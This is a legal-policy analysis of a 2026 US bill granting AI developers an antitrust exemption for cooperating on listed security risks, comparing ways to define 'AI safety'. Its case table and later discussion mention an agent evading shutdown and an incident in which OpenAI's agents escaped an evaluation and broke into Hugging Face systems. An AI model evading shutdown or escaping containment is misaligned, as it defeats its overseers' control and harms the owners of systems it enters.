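The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a defendant must raise and prove it. Companies would have to show by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that they acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill specifies. This follows the ordinary rule for antitrust exemptions, so the bill mostly confirms what judges would have required anyway.

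The exemption would raise companies' chance of winning, which is valuable when a claim is worth $600 million after trebling, but they would still pay for most of a lawsuit. A defence that depends on motives is seldom enough for a judge to dismiss a complaint early, so the plaintiffs would usually get to read internal documents and question executives first.

According to the sponsors' summary, price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation and boycotts remain illegal. The bill's text adds exchanges of price or cost information to that list, but applies the list only to the sharing of information and assistance, not to joint delays. An agreement on prices still would not qualify for the exemption, because fixing a price does not delay or limit AI. The treatment of boycotts is less clear. If three developers agreed to release a powerful cyber model only to trusted defenders, an excluded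 security company might call the agreement a boycott, but the bill would not automatically deny the developers the exemption. The drafters may have intended this, since such limited releases are one of the main things Just Security wants companies to be able to coordinate.

#### Injunctions

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates the antitrust laws if the companies fail to prove their defence. The Attorney General could also do so by showing that the companies' actions are "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase" in covered risks, even if they acted honestly for a covered purpose.

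A change of administration could matter a great deal, even if the definition stayed the same. Suppose four American developers delay a model for six months because it is very good at attacking computer networks. A new Attorney General argues that the delay lets Chinese state laboratories catch up, so that risk (A) rises by more than risk (B) falls. The bill gives no method for comparing the two, and experts disagree about whether a pause helps or hurts. The companies could no longer be confident that their agreement would last.

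Under the July bill, however, the government would have to persuade a judge. In Latta's version, the exemption disappeared once the Attorney General or the FTC determined that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". A hostile FTC chairman could have made that determination, and private plaintiffs might have relied on it to claim past damages. Under the July bill, a net increase in risk would remove only the protection against an injunction, so companies that had acted in good faith would have to stop but would not owe damages for cooperating. That is a substantial improvement for anyone who wants the exemption to mean the same thing under different governments.

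### The definition applied to nine cases

The table applies the list to the eight cases from the discussion of "safety" and "security", and to OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

| Case | Covered? | Risk | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a bioweapon | Yes | (B) | The help must be substantial |
| A foreign state steals model weights | Yes for the four covered nations | (A), (F) | For any other state, how dangerous the model is |
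| Criminals with no state link steal model weights | Arguable | (F) | How dangerous the model is |
| An agent evades shutdown | Yes | (D) | The loss of control must be substantial |
| A hiring system discriminates | No | None | |
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | No | None | |
| Deepfakes mislead voters in an election | Arguable | (A) | Whether a covered nation is responsible |
| A model's answers have a political slant | Usually no | (A) at most | Whether a covered nation trained or deployed it |
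| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | (D) | |

The bill treats the two thefts differently, which none of the meanings of "safety" or "security" did. If China steals a model's weights, the companies need not show that the model is dangerous, because risk (F) covers any unauthorised access for the benefit of a covered nation. The "significant threat" that risk (A) requires therefore matters little in such a case. If a criminal gang steals the weights, the theft must create a substantial risk of one of the other listed consequences. Stealing a model that can write cyber weapons would meet that test, but stealing one that answers customers' questions about parcels would not.

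Companies might begin sharing information before they knew who the thief was, and therefore which rule applied. The exemption would probably still cover them if they honestly suspected a covered nation, because it depends on their purpose and the definition of "AI security risk" includes the word "potential". The bill has no provision for cases where the suspicion was unreasonable.

Distillation by a private Chinese company raises a similar difficulty, even though the sponsors advertise the bill as a remedy for it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3. Risk (A) requires a covered nation or an entity it owns, controls or directs, so Moonshot's American rivals would have to argue that Beijing directed the company or that China benefited from the distillation. They have a better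 argument under the other half of risk (F), because distilling a model with strong cyber abilities may create a substantial risk that somebody uses the copy to build a weapon. That argument would not work for a model without dangerous abilities.

The bill is still much clearer on distillation than the 2015 cybersecurity law, which excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. The bill treats systematic querying to copy a model as unauthorised access, whatever kind of account the company used.

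Biased hiring and the self-harm chatbot are plainly outside the list. Risk (C) mentions public health, but only where critical infrastructure fails. In the earlier example of an exemption "for AI safety", four developers agreed to hold back companion chatbots that encourage self-harm. This bill would not protect them, and their lawyers could tell them so in 2034 without researching what its terms meant when it was written. Parents might reasonably object to that result, but a company would at least know it in advance.

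Whether the definition covers an election deepfake depends almost entirely on who makes it. A video that a Russian intelligence service made with AI to mislead American voters would be covered, because it might pose a significant threat to national security, but the same video from a domestic campaign would not. This distinction between foreign and domestic actors also applies to slanted chatbots, and it resembles Lutnick's 2025 instructions to the testing office. It also keeps developers from using the exemption to agree on how their models should discuss American politics, so neither party has much reason to fear the definition on that ground.

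The Hugging Face incident is the best test of whether "security" includes accidents. Holland & Knight calls it the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. Risk (D) covers the agents' escape directly because it refers to the ability to "contain" a system. Risk (F) fits less well because it concerns unauthorised access to AI, and in this case the AI gained access to someone else's computers.

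Under the bill, OpenAI could have told Anthropic and Google how its agents escaped without notifying the government. If the three companies had then agreed to suspend similar cyber tests until they had stronger barriers, they would have had to notify the Justice Department first, because limits on testing and evaluation count as restrictions.

The joint limit on capability that OpenAI proposed in November is harder to classify. Its first threshold would depend on whether people can monitor the models, which matches risk (D). Developers could also cite risk (E) if they feared that the next models would automate AI research. But the notice has to identify a specific risk, and the list doesn't cover a general slowdown to let society prepare or a pause to give workers time to find other jobs.

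### Definitions from other laws

The bill takes the definitions of four important terms from other statutes. "Artificial intelligence" comes from section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019, "covered nation" from a section of title 10 of the U.S. Code, and "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the 2015 cybersecurity law. The bill cites each source by section number without adding "as amended" or "as in effect on the date of enactment". Under the rule the Supreme Court described in *Jam*, a court would normally read the cited sections as they stood when the bill became law.

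#### Artificial intelligence

The 2019 definition differs from the one in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which Trump borrowed for his order on "Super Intelligence". The 2019 definition lists five kinds of system and technique, including any artificial system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience. The definition in 9401(3) refers to "human-defined objectives". Risk (D) concerns agents that have begun to pursue goals of their own, and these fit the 2019 wording better.

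The 2019 definition is also extremely broad, covering nearly all machine learning. This does little harm because the bill's list of risks limits its scope. For example, a spam filter may count as artificial intelligence, but it does not pose a risk such as helping someone make a nerve agent.

The new statutory definition that Kratsios is tasked with drafting could still cause problems for the exemption. If Congress rewrote section 238(g) after passing the exemption, a judge would probably keep applying the old five-part text. But if Congress instead declared that every reference to "artificial intelligence" in federal law now means "Super Intelligence", defined by the abilities of frontier systems, the change would apply to the exemption too. Developers could then lose protection for cooperating on a small model that only designs proteins, even though such a model might help somebody make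 a biological weapon.

#### Covered nations

Section 4872 of title 10 restricts the Pentagon's purchases of certain magnets and metals from hostile countries. Congress could amend its list of countries for reasons unrelated to AI. If it added a fifth country in 2029 because of a dispute over tungsten, under the usual rule the exemption would still use the original list of four. Developers who agreed on defences against the fifth country's spies would then have to show that the threatened theft created one of the other risks. If Congress removed Iran after a peace settlement, Iran would still count as hostile under the exemption.

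Either outcome would surprise someone who looked up the current section. A judge might follow the current list, reasoning that Congress wanted the exemption to cover the country's current enemies. *Jam* would not clearly prevent this, because the Court did not have to decide how to read a reference to a numbered section. Companies that relied on a recent addition to the list would still be taking a risk.

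#### Terms from the 2015 cybersecurity law

The two terms from the 2015 law determine whom the exemption protects and against which claims. A "non-Federal entity" can be a private company or a state or local government but not a foreign power, so a laboratory controlled by the Chinese government could not join a protected agreement. "Antitrust laws" includes the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition and any state antitrust law that is consistent with federal law.

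That last condition could have left companies exposed to the strictest state statutes, because a statute stricter than federal law might not be "consistent" with it. Unlike both earlier versions, the July bill includes a sentence that treats these laws as consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". This seems to be an attempt to bring stricter state laws within the exemption, but the wording is obscure enough that a state attorney general might contest it.

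The 2015 law will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, whereas the antitrust bill has no expiry date. If the exemption were already in force when the older law lapsed, the borrowed definitions should remain valid, because a later repeal, like a later amendment, normally does not affect a reference to a numbered section. This would be less certain if Congress passed the exemption during a lapse, because the definitions it refers to would not be in effect.

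A judge would very likely use the old words anyway, since Congress must have meant something by the reference. But a plaintiff could argue that "antitrust laws" reverts to its usual federal meaning, set out in the Clayton Act of 1914, which includes neither state law nor the FTC's own statute. Companies would then have a defence against Sherman Act claims but not against the same claims under state law.

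Several bills would extend the 2015 law. One is the Great American AI Act, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote that act, also cosponsored the antitrust bill, but the antitrust bill contains no such extension. Copying the two definitions into its text would take only a few lines.

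## Ways to write the definition, tested against a change of government

The July bill combines the word "security" with a list of dangers. Congress could instead leave the term undefined, put a neutral label on the list, let an agency write the definition, or adopt a technical standard from outside government. Whichever it chooses, it must decide how many dangers the exemption should cover, and commentators disagree about how many.

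### Broad or narrow scope

Felstead argued in his 2025 paper for cooperation against a limited group of dangers. He separated the "security, misuse and control" problems of advanced AI, often called catastrophic risk, from its effects on jobs and from ethical questions such as biased government decisions and mass surveillance. He wants rivals to work together since a developer in a race may cut its testing short because the others will not wait, and no company can solve that alone. That reason applies less well to biased hiring software, because discrimination law already binds each employer that uses the software, whatever its rivals do.

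The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, wants broader protection. In comments sent in May, it asked the FTC and the Justice Department, which were considering new guidance on cooperation between competitors, to shelter joint work on cybersecurity and on "more dynamic AI safety issues like model drift and hallucinations". Model drift is a change in a model's behaviour over time, and a hallucination is a false answer presented as fact. The group points out that safety and security can overlap. An attacker who slips bad data into a training set may cause false answers, and engineers who see only the answers may not know whether the cause was an attack or an accident.

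This is a good reason to let engineers compare notes about unexplained faults, but a weaker reason to let companies delay products together, because developers compete on accuracy and an agreement about hallucinations could turn into an agreement about quality. The group partly deals with this by endorsing limits from Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would deny protection to "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation". A naked agreement has no real purpose except to restrict competition, so a genuine safety pause might escape the ban, though a plaintiff would certainly argue otherwise. The group's proposal therefore covers more subjects than the July bill but gives less certain protection to a pause.

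In his 2026 article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Felstead also treats the two kinds of cooperation differently. He suggests that Congress protect agreements that restrict output only when they respond to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous capability. The process would have to be "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable". Congress could similarly list many dangers that companies may discuss with each other, but only a few for which they may jointly withhold models.

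The main criticism of a narrow scope comes from *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law. The proposal focuses on cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and self-improving AI. Khan calls this focus defensible, because catastrophes are most likely in those areas, but also convenient for developers, because it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud, job losses and consumer harms, which drive most AI regulation.

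Her criticism is strong against a law that imposes duties, because a developer has no duty under that law to address the harms it omits. It is much weaker against an antitrust exemption. If Congress leaves discrimination out of the definition, the antitrust laws still apply to agreements about discrimination, and so do the laws against discrimination.

### Five drafting choices

#### Leave "AI safety" undefined

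A bill that leaves "AI safety" undefined is the easiest to pass, because members of Congress who disagree about bias or misinformation can vote for the same words. The term can also cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. Judges would look for its ordinary meaning when the law was enacted, so a later president could not change the law by using a different word.

But companies would not know what the term covered until a court ruled. Khan makes this point about another phrase in OpenAI's proposal, "the same frontier safety risks". She argues that Congress must define it precisely or "it will be defined for Congress by litigation".

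OpenAI's charter shows why the word "safety" needs a definition. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead points out that the charter never explains what makes a project safety-conscious. If a rival asked OpenAI to honour the promise, the two companies would have to decide that themselves, and a judge might disagree with their answer.

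Supporters could reply that companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it gives its view of a specific plan. Felstead mentions this route but considers it more onerous than general guidance. A favourable answer would reassure the companies about the department's intentions, but it would not stop customers or rivals from suing, and the next administration might answer differently.

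#### Use "AI security" with a list of harms

The July bill takes this approach, and its greatest advantage is political. Its sponsors present it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) cites the White House's accusation that China is running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. A Republican who would not sponsor a bill on "AI safety" can sponsor this one, even though its list includes loss of control.

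The "national security" label may not stay popular. Lutnick has already accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for censorship. A plaintiff could also argue that the label covers only threats from enemies, and so excludes accidents.

Judges would probably reject that argument, since they nearly always follow a definition rather than its label. Drafters could remove most of the remaining doubt by adding that a risk counts "whether or not any person intends harm". The fourth risk in the U.S. Senate text only implies this.

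#### Use a neutral label with a list of harms

Hardly anyone uses the phrase "covered risk" outside a statute or an insurance policy, so no politician is likely to campaign against it. Because the phrase has almost no ordinary meaning, it also leaves less room for the argument that succeeded in *Bond*, where the Supreme Court compared a definition with the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon".

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill in July that would create an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board" within NIST (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill concerns models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety". The board's name is fairly neutral because it contains neither "safety" nor "security", although the definition uses both words.

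A neutral label does not help win votes. Most members of Congress can explain to voters why they supported a bill against espionage, but few would want to explain "covered risk". Opponents can also ignore the label and attack the list of risks, and a list that included bias would be controversial under any name.

Congress can win votes by putting "security" in the law's title and "covered risk" in its operative definition. Judges normally consult a title only when the text is unclear. But a disputed item on the list of covered risks will remain disputed, so drafters who want the law to last have reason to leave it out.

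#### Let an agency define the term

Agencies can respond to a new danger faster than Congress can, and their staff may understand it better. Several 2026 proposals would give officials some power to respond. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft Great American AI Act would let the commerce secretary make rules setting minimum quality standards.

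Two bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further by creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Casar's version generally defines an advanced system by the computing power used to train it. The threshold would start at 10²⁵ operations, and the head of the new department would adjust it every year.

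Letting an official adjust a number within the definition is much safer than letting the official write the definition. If an official could decide what "AI safety" meant, a government that disliked the term could reduce it to almost nothing, and the next government could expand it to include bias. Khan warns that an "adaptive" institution is also a discretionary one, open to influence by "the most technically capable party before it". For an antitrust exemption, that party would be the developers who wanted the exemption widened.

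Rules can also take years to write. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and Khan notes that the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later. Developers who had to wait that long for a definition would have no usable exemption in the meantime.

Defenders of agencies can point to the procedure for making binding rules. Officials must publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons, and a court can strike down a rule they have not justified. Khan sees this process as protection against capture by industry and criticises OpenAI's proposal for leaving it out.

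As a safeguard, Congress could write the initial list of risks itself and let the agency add to it but never remove anything. Each addition would apply only to future agreements. This would be better than a fully delegated definition, although a government friendly to the developers could still add too many risks.

#### Adopt an outside technical standard

The definition could refer to an outside standard, which should not change whenever a new party takes office because engineers would maintain it. One candidate is the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief on the information AI developers should share. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes one of its main categories, flaws that may compromise the "safety, security, or intended functionality" of a model, with examples including jailbreaks and poisoned training data. People who work on models would recognise these problems immediately.

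However, Felstead's 2025 paper lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If Congress adopted the Forum's document, these companies would in effect have written their own antitrust exemption. The phrase "intended functionality" would also cover almost any software bug. If the law automatically followed later editions of the document, a private group could change federal law, which would raise constitutional questions.

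The most serious dangers are the hardest to standardise. Khan reports that there is no agreed method of measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. The voluntary commitments, state laws and European code do not share definitions or thresholds.

Advocates of standards could answer by giving standards a smaller role. Congress would list the risks the law covers, and a company could offer its compliance with a named edition of a published test as evidence of a genuine safety purpose. This would help the company meet the burden of proof that the July bill places on it.

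### Supporting devices and their costs

A list of harms can go out of date, and it may depend on offices and statutes that later governments change. Drafters can protect it in several ways, but each has drawbacks.

A residual clause extends a list to unnamed harms, for example with the words "any other risk of comparable severity". It is the simplest way to fix an incomplete list, but also the easiest way to stretch one. Judges usually limit such words to things that resemble the named items, which works when the items have something obvious in common. The July bill has no residual clause. If Congress added one, a court would struggle to decide what an unlisted risk had to resemble, because the six listed risks range from the theft of a model to the failure of a power grid. Congress could limit the clause to risks with a physical result, such as death or serious injury.

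A definition can settle likely arguments by expressly excluding certain risks or activities. Congress could exclude any risk that consists only of the opinions a model expresses, which would answer critics who regard safety as a cover for censorship. But an exclusion can also remove useful conduct from the definition along with the abuse it targets.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others a preview of its Mythos model for defensive security work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that some antitrust experts thought the coalition risked violating the Sherman Act. A definition that excluded every agreement limiting access to a model would rule out such projects. Abbott's version excludes only access rules "lacking technical or investment-based justification", so the companies could still defend their choice of recipients,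 but they might need a trial to do so.

Severity thresholds, such as California's requirement of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, exclude small problems and give lawyers a number to apply. But companies would rely on the exemption before any harm had happened, when nobody could know how many people a flaw might injure. A threshold therefore suits a six-month delay better than a same-day warning from one engineer to another. Words such as "serious" are more flexible but leave more to the judge. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal relies on the term "severe risk" in its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability without defining it.

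Citing an existing definition saves drafters from writing a new one and keeps related laws consistent. A January 2025 order defined artificial intelligence by citing 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) (White House, 2025), and Trump's later order on "Super Intelligence" used the same section. An exemption could cite it too, either as it reads on a fixed date or as later amended.

A lawyer may have to look up an old version of the U.S. Code to apply a frozen reference, because it excludes later amendments. A moving reference includes them, so a committee that rewrote the definition for a research programme could change an antitrust exemption without noticing. Congress can avoid both problems by copying the definition into the exemption, but federal law would then have one more definition of AI, which Congress would have to update separately.

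A sunset clause can persuade sceptics to vote for an exemption, because Congress will have to check later whether companies have abused it. The Great American AI Act uses expiry dates for different purposes. It would end its ban on state laws about developing AI models after three years and keep the 2015 cybersecurity law in force until 2035, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Obernolte's office.

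The disadvantage of a sunset is that a later Congress can end the exemption by doing nothing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, told Transformer that change can be slow and then come in short spurts of legislation, perhaps after a frightening event. If he is right, the expiry date could easily fall in a quiet period, when few members are paying attention. Drafters could limit the damage by still protecting agreements companies made before that date. Alternatively, they could make the statute permanent and limit the length of each joint delay, which would meet much of Felstead's demand for a time limit.

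### Why a law that names an office needs a successor clause

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan hoped the Great American AI Act would last. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their view that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". But their June 2026 draft refers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by name, and the center had been renamed by November.

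The draft would require a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violating the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

If Congress had passed the draft in July, the office's legal name would probably have stayed the same while its website used the new one, because Trump's September order applies only to non-statutory documents. A developer with 24 hours to report an incident would have found the right address fairly easily. The NIST page for the renamed office still lists an assessment under the old initials.

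A reorganisation would cause more difficulty than a new name. A commerce secretary could leave the Center with two employees and move the testing to another bureau, but developers would still have to send their reports to the Center because the law named it. If a statute mentioned an office that Congress had never established, a president could abolish the office and leave companies with a duty to notify a body that no longer existed.

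A successor clause would send the reports to whichever office takes over the work, whatever its name, or to a cabinet secretary if no office does. But the executive could then move the work, and the reports with it, perhaps to a White House group that publishes nothing. If officials split the work between two offices, companies would have to guess which was the successor. Congress can avoid some of these problems by giving the power to the secretary in the first place.

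The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the Center's role into law, which Transformer argues would help protect it from a hostile administration. But Congress could protect the office without making any definition of AI safety more durable.

The antitrust bill also depends on a named official. Companies must send notices of a joint delay to the head of the Antitrust Division, and the bill has no successor clause. If a later government reorganised the division, a company that notified the wrong person could lose the exemption and face treble damages. The 13 July version named the Attorney General, which was safer because that office has existed since 1789.

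### A model definition

The wording below is the author's illustration, and no legislator has proposed it. It combines a neutral label with a list of harms and several of the supporting devices. It would replace only the definition, so the July bill's rules on good faith, exclusive purpose and notice would still apply.

> **Author's illustration**
>
> (1) "Covered risk" means a material risk, whether or not any person intends harm, that:
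>
> (a) an AI system will substantially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
>
> (b) an AI system, or someone using one, will break into or seriously damage computer systems or essential services;
>
> (c) an AI system will escape the monitoring or control of the people responsible for it;
>
> (d) someone will steal an AI system, or copy it without permission, and so create a risk described in (a), (b) or (c); or
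>
> (e) an AI system will cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, in one event or in several events with the same cause.
>
> (2) Companies may rely on (1)(e) to exchange information or assistance, but not to delay or limit an AI system.
>
> (3) A risk is not a covered risk if it consists only of opinions that an AI system expresses, or of a company's loss of revenue.
>
> (4) "AI system" means software that uses patterns learned from data to produce predictions, content, decisions or actions, whatever name another law gives it. A later law changes this meaning only if it amends this paragraph.
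>
> (5) A reference in this Act to an office includes any office that takes over its work. If no office does so, the reference is to the Attorney General.

Paragraph (1)(e) is a residual clause with a threshold, and paragraph (2) makes stretching it less dangerous. A company could cite an unforeseen harm as a reason to warn its rivals, but not as a reason to agree with them to keep a product off the market. Unlike California's threshold, this one counts several events with the same cause together, so developers could exchange warnings about a chatbot likely to encourage many teenagers to harm themselves over several years.

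The definition leaves out some things that the July bill covers. Paragraph (1)(d) would not cover China's theft of a model with no dangerous abilities, whereas the July bill covers any theft for China's benefit. Banks, who presented his bill as a defence against espionage, might reasonably refuse to accept that omission. The words "material", "substantially" and "seriously" would still lead to lawsuits, as similar words in the July bill would. Paragraph (4) also leaves out older AI that follows rules written by hand, but such programs are unlikely to create most of the listed risks.

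### Five political tests

The table applies five changes to each drafting choice and to the model definition. "Holds" means the exemption would probably cover the same conduct as before, although any Congress could repeal it.

| Approach | A government calls safety censorship | A government extends safety to bias | Officials rename or abolish the named agency | Congress replaces "artificial intelligence" in federal law | A new kind of harm appears |
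|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" undefined | Holds in court, but companies may avoid relying on it | Arguable, because people already disagreed about the meaning | Holds if the law names no agency | Arguable | Arguable, and known only after a lawsuit |
| "AI security" with a list | Holds | Holds | Weak if companies must notify a named official | Depends on the cross-reference | Fails unless it leads to a listed harm |
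| Neutral label with a list | Holds | Holds | Weak if companies must notify a named official | Depends on the cross-reference | Fails unless it leads to a listed harm |
| Agency definition | Fails if the agency narrows its rule | Fails if the agency widens its rule | Weak without a successor clause | Depends on the wording of the agency's powers | Holds once the agency adds the harm |
| Outside standard | Holds for a fixed edition | Holds for a fixed edition | Holds if a private body owns the standard | Holds if the standard defines AI itself | Fails for a fixed edition |
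| Author's illustration | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds unless Congress overrides paragraph (4) | Protects warnings about severe physical harm, but not joint delays |

The lists pass the first two tests because officials cannot shorten or lengthen a statute. A hostile government could still discourage companies, for instance by asking courts for injunctions against their agreements. The Great American AI Act would address complaints about censorship separately, by directing the commerce secretary to study how the government pressures AI companies over content moderation. This would give legislators who worry about censorship their own provision without requiring a change to the definition of catastrophic risk. However, a study is a modest concession and may not satisfy them.

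A future government could plausibly extend safety to bias, as the Biden administration did. Biden opened his order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by warning of "societal harms such as fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation". Democrats will soon control Congress again, and in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for laws on both frontier model safety and civil rights.

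If Congress passed an exemption for "AI safety" in 2027 without defining the term, developers could cite Biden's order as evidence that it included bias. But a plaintiff could cite the same sentence of the order to argue the opposite, because it lists risks to national security separately from societal harms. The sentence also names stifled competition as a danger of irresponsible AI, which would make it awkward for a company to cite when defending an agreement with its rivals. If the exemption instead listed the risks it covered, Congress would have to vote to add bias, and members would have to decide whether they meant Biden's kind of bias or Trump's.

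Congress has not yet replaced "artificial intelligence" in any statute. If it did, the new term could conflict with the Sanders and Casar bills, which use "superintelligence" in the researchers' older sense. The bills would ban "artificial superintelligence", which they define as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

If Congress adopted both the president's term and the ban, the government would use almost the same name for an ordinary spam filter and a prohibited machine. An exemption with its own definition of an AI system would avoid most of the confusion. Paragraph (4) of the illustration cannot make the definition permanent, because a later Congress could change the law, but it would give judges a reason not to treat a general change of vocabulary as a change to the exemption.

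### Where a list of harms loses

Suppose that in 2031 developers discover that their newest models persuade some patients to stop taking prescribed medicine. Nobody designed the models to do this, patients are free to close the program, and the companies can still switch the models off. Dozens of people have died, and each company fears that its customers will leave if it alone withdraws its model.

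None of the July bill's six risks clearly covers this danger. The companies could probably discuss it with modest legal risk under existing law, but they could not rely on the exemption if they withdrew the models together. The author's illustration would protect their warnings and test results if they could show a material risk to more than 50 people, but not a joint withdrawal.

An undefined "AI safety" exemption would give the companies a much better argument. Most people would call this a safety problem, and judges can apply old words to dangers that legislators did not foresee. An agency with the power to add risks to the definition could give the companies more certainty, if it acted quickly. A list fails in this case because only Congress can extend it, which is also why it resists political change. Congress legislates on AI in bursts and might take years to extend the list. Patients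 would be at risk in the meantime unless each developer acted alone or a regulator ordered them all to stop.

A list also appeals less to legislators whose main concerns it omits. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the Great American AI Act would give away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". She was objecting to the act's limits on state laws, which an antitrust exemption need not contain. But the July bill has nothing on children or chatbots, so a member of Congress who worries mainly about those subjects might not put much effort into passing or defending it.

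Companies can also influence a list before it becomes law. Distillation threatens national security when it transfers dangerous abilities to a hostile state, but it threatens developers' revenue too, by helping rivals build cheaper models. The July bill names distillation, so developers would start from a strong legal position if they jointly restricted access to their models to prevent it. Under a general term such as "AI safety", a judge could more easily ask whether a particular restriction made anyone safer.
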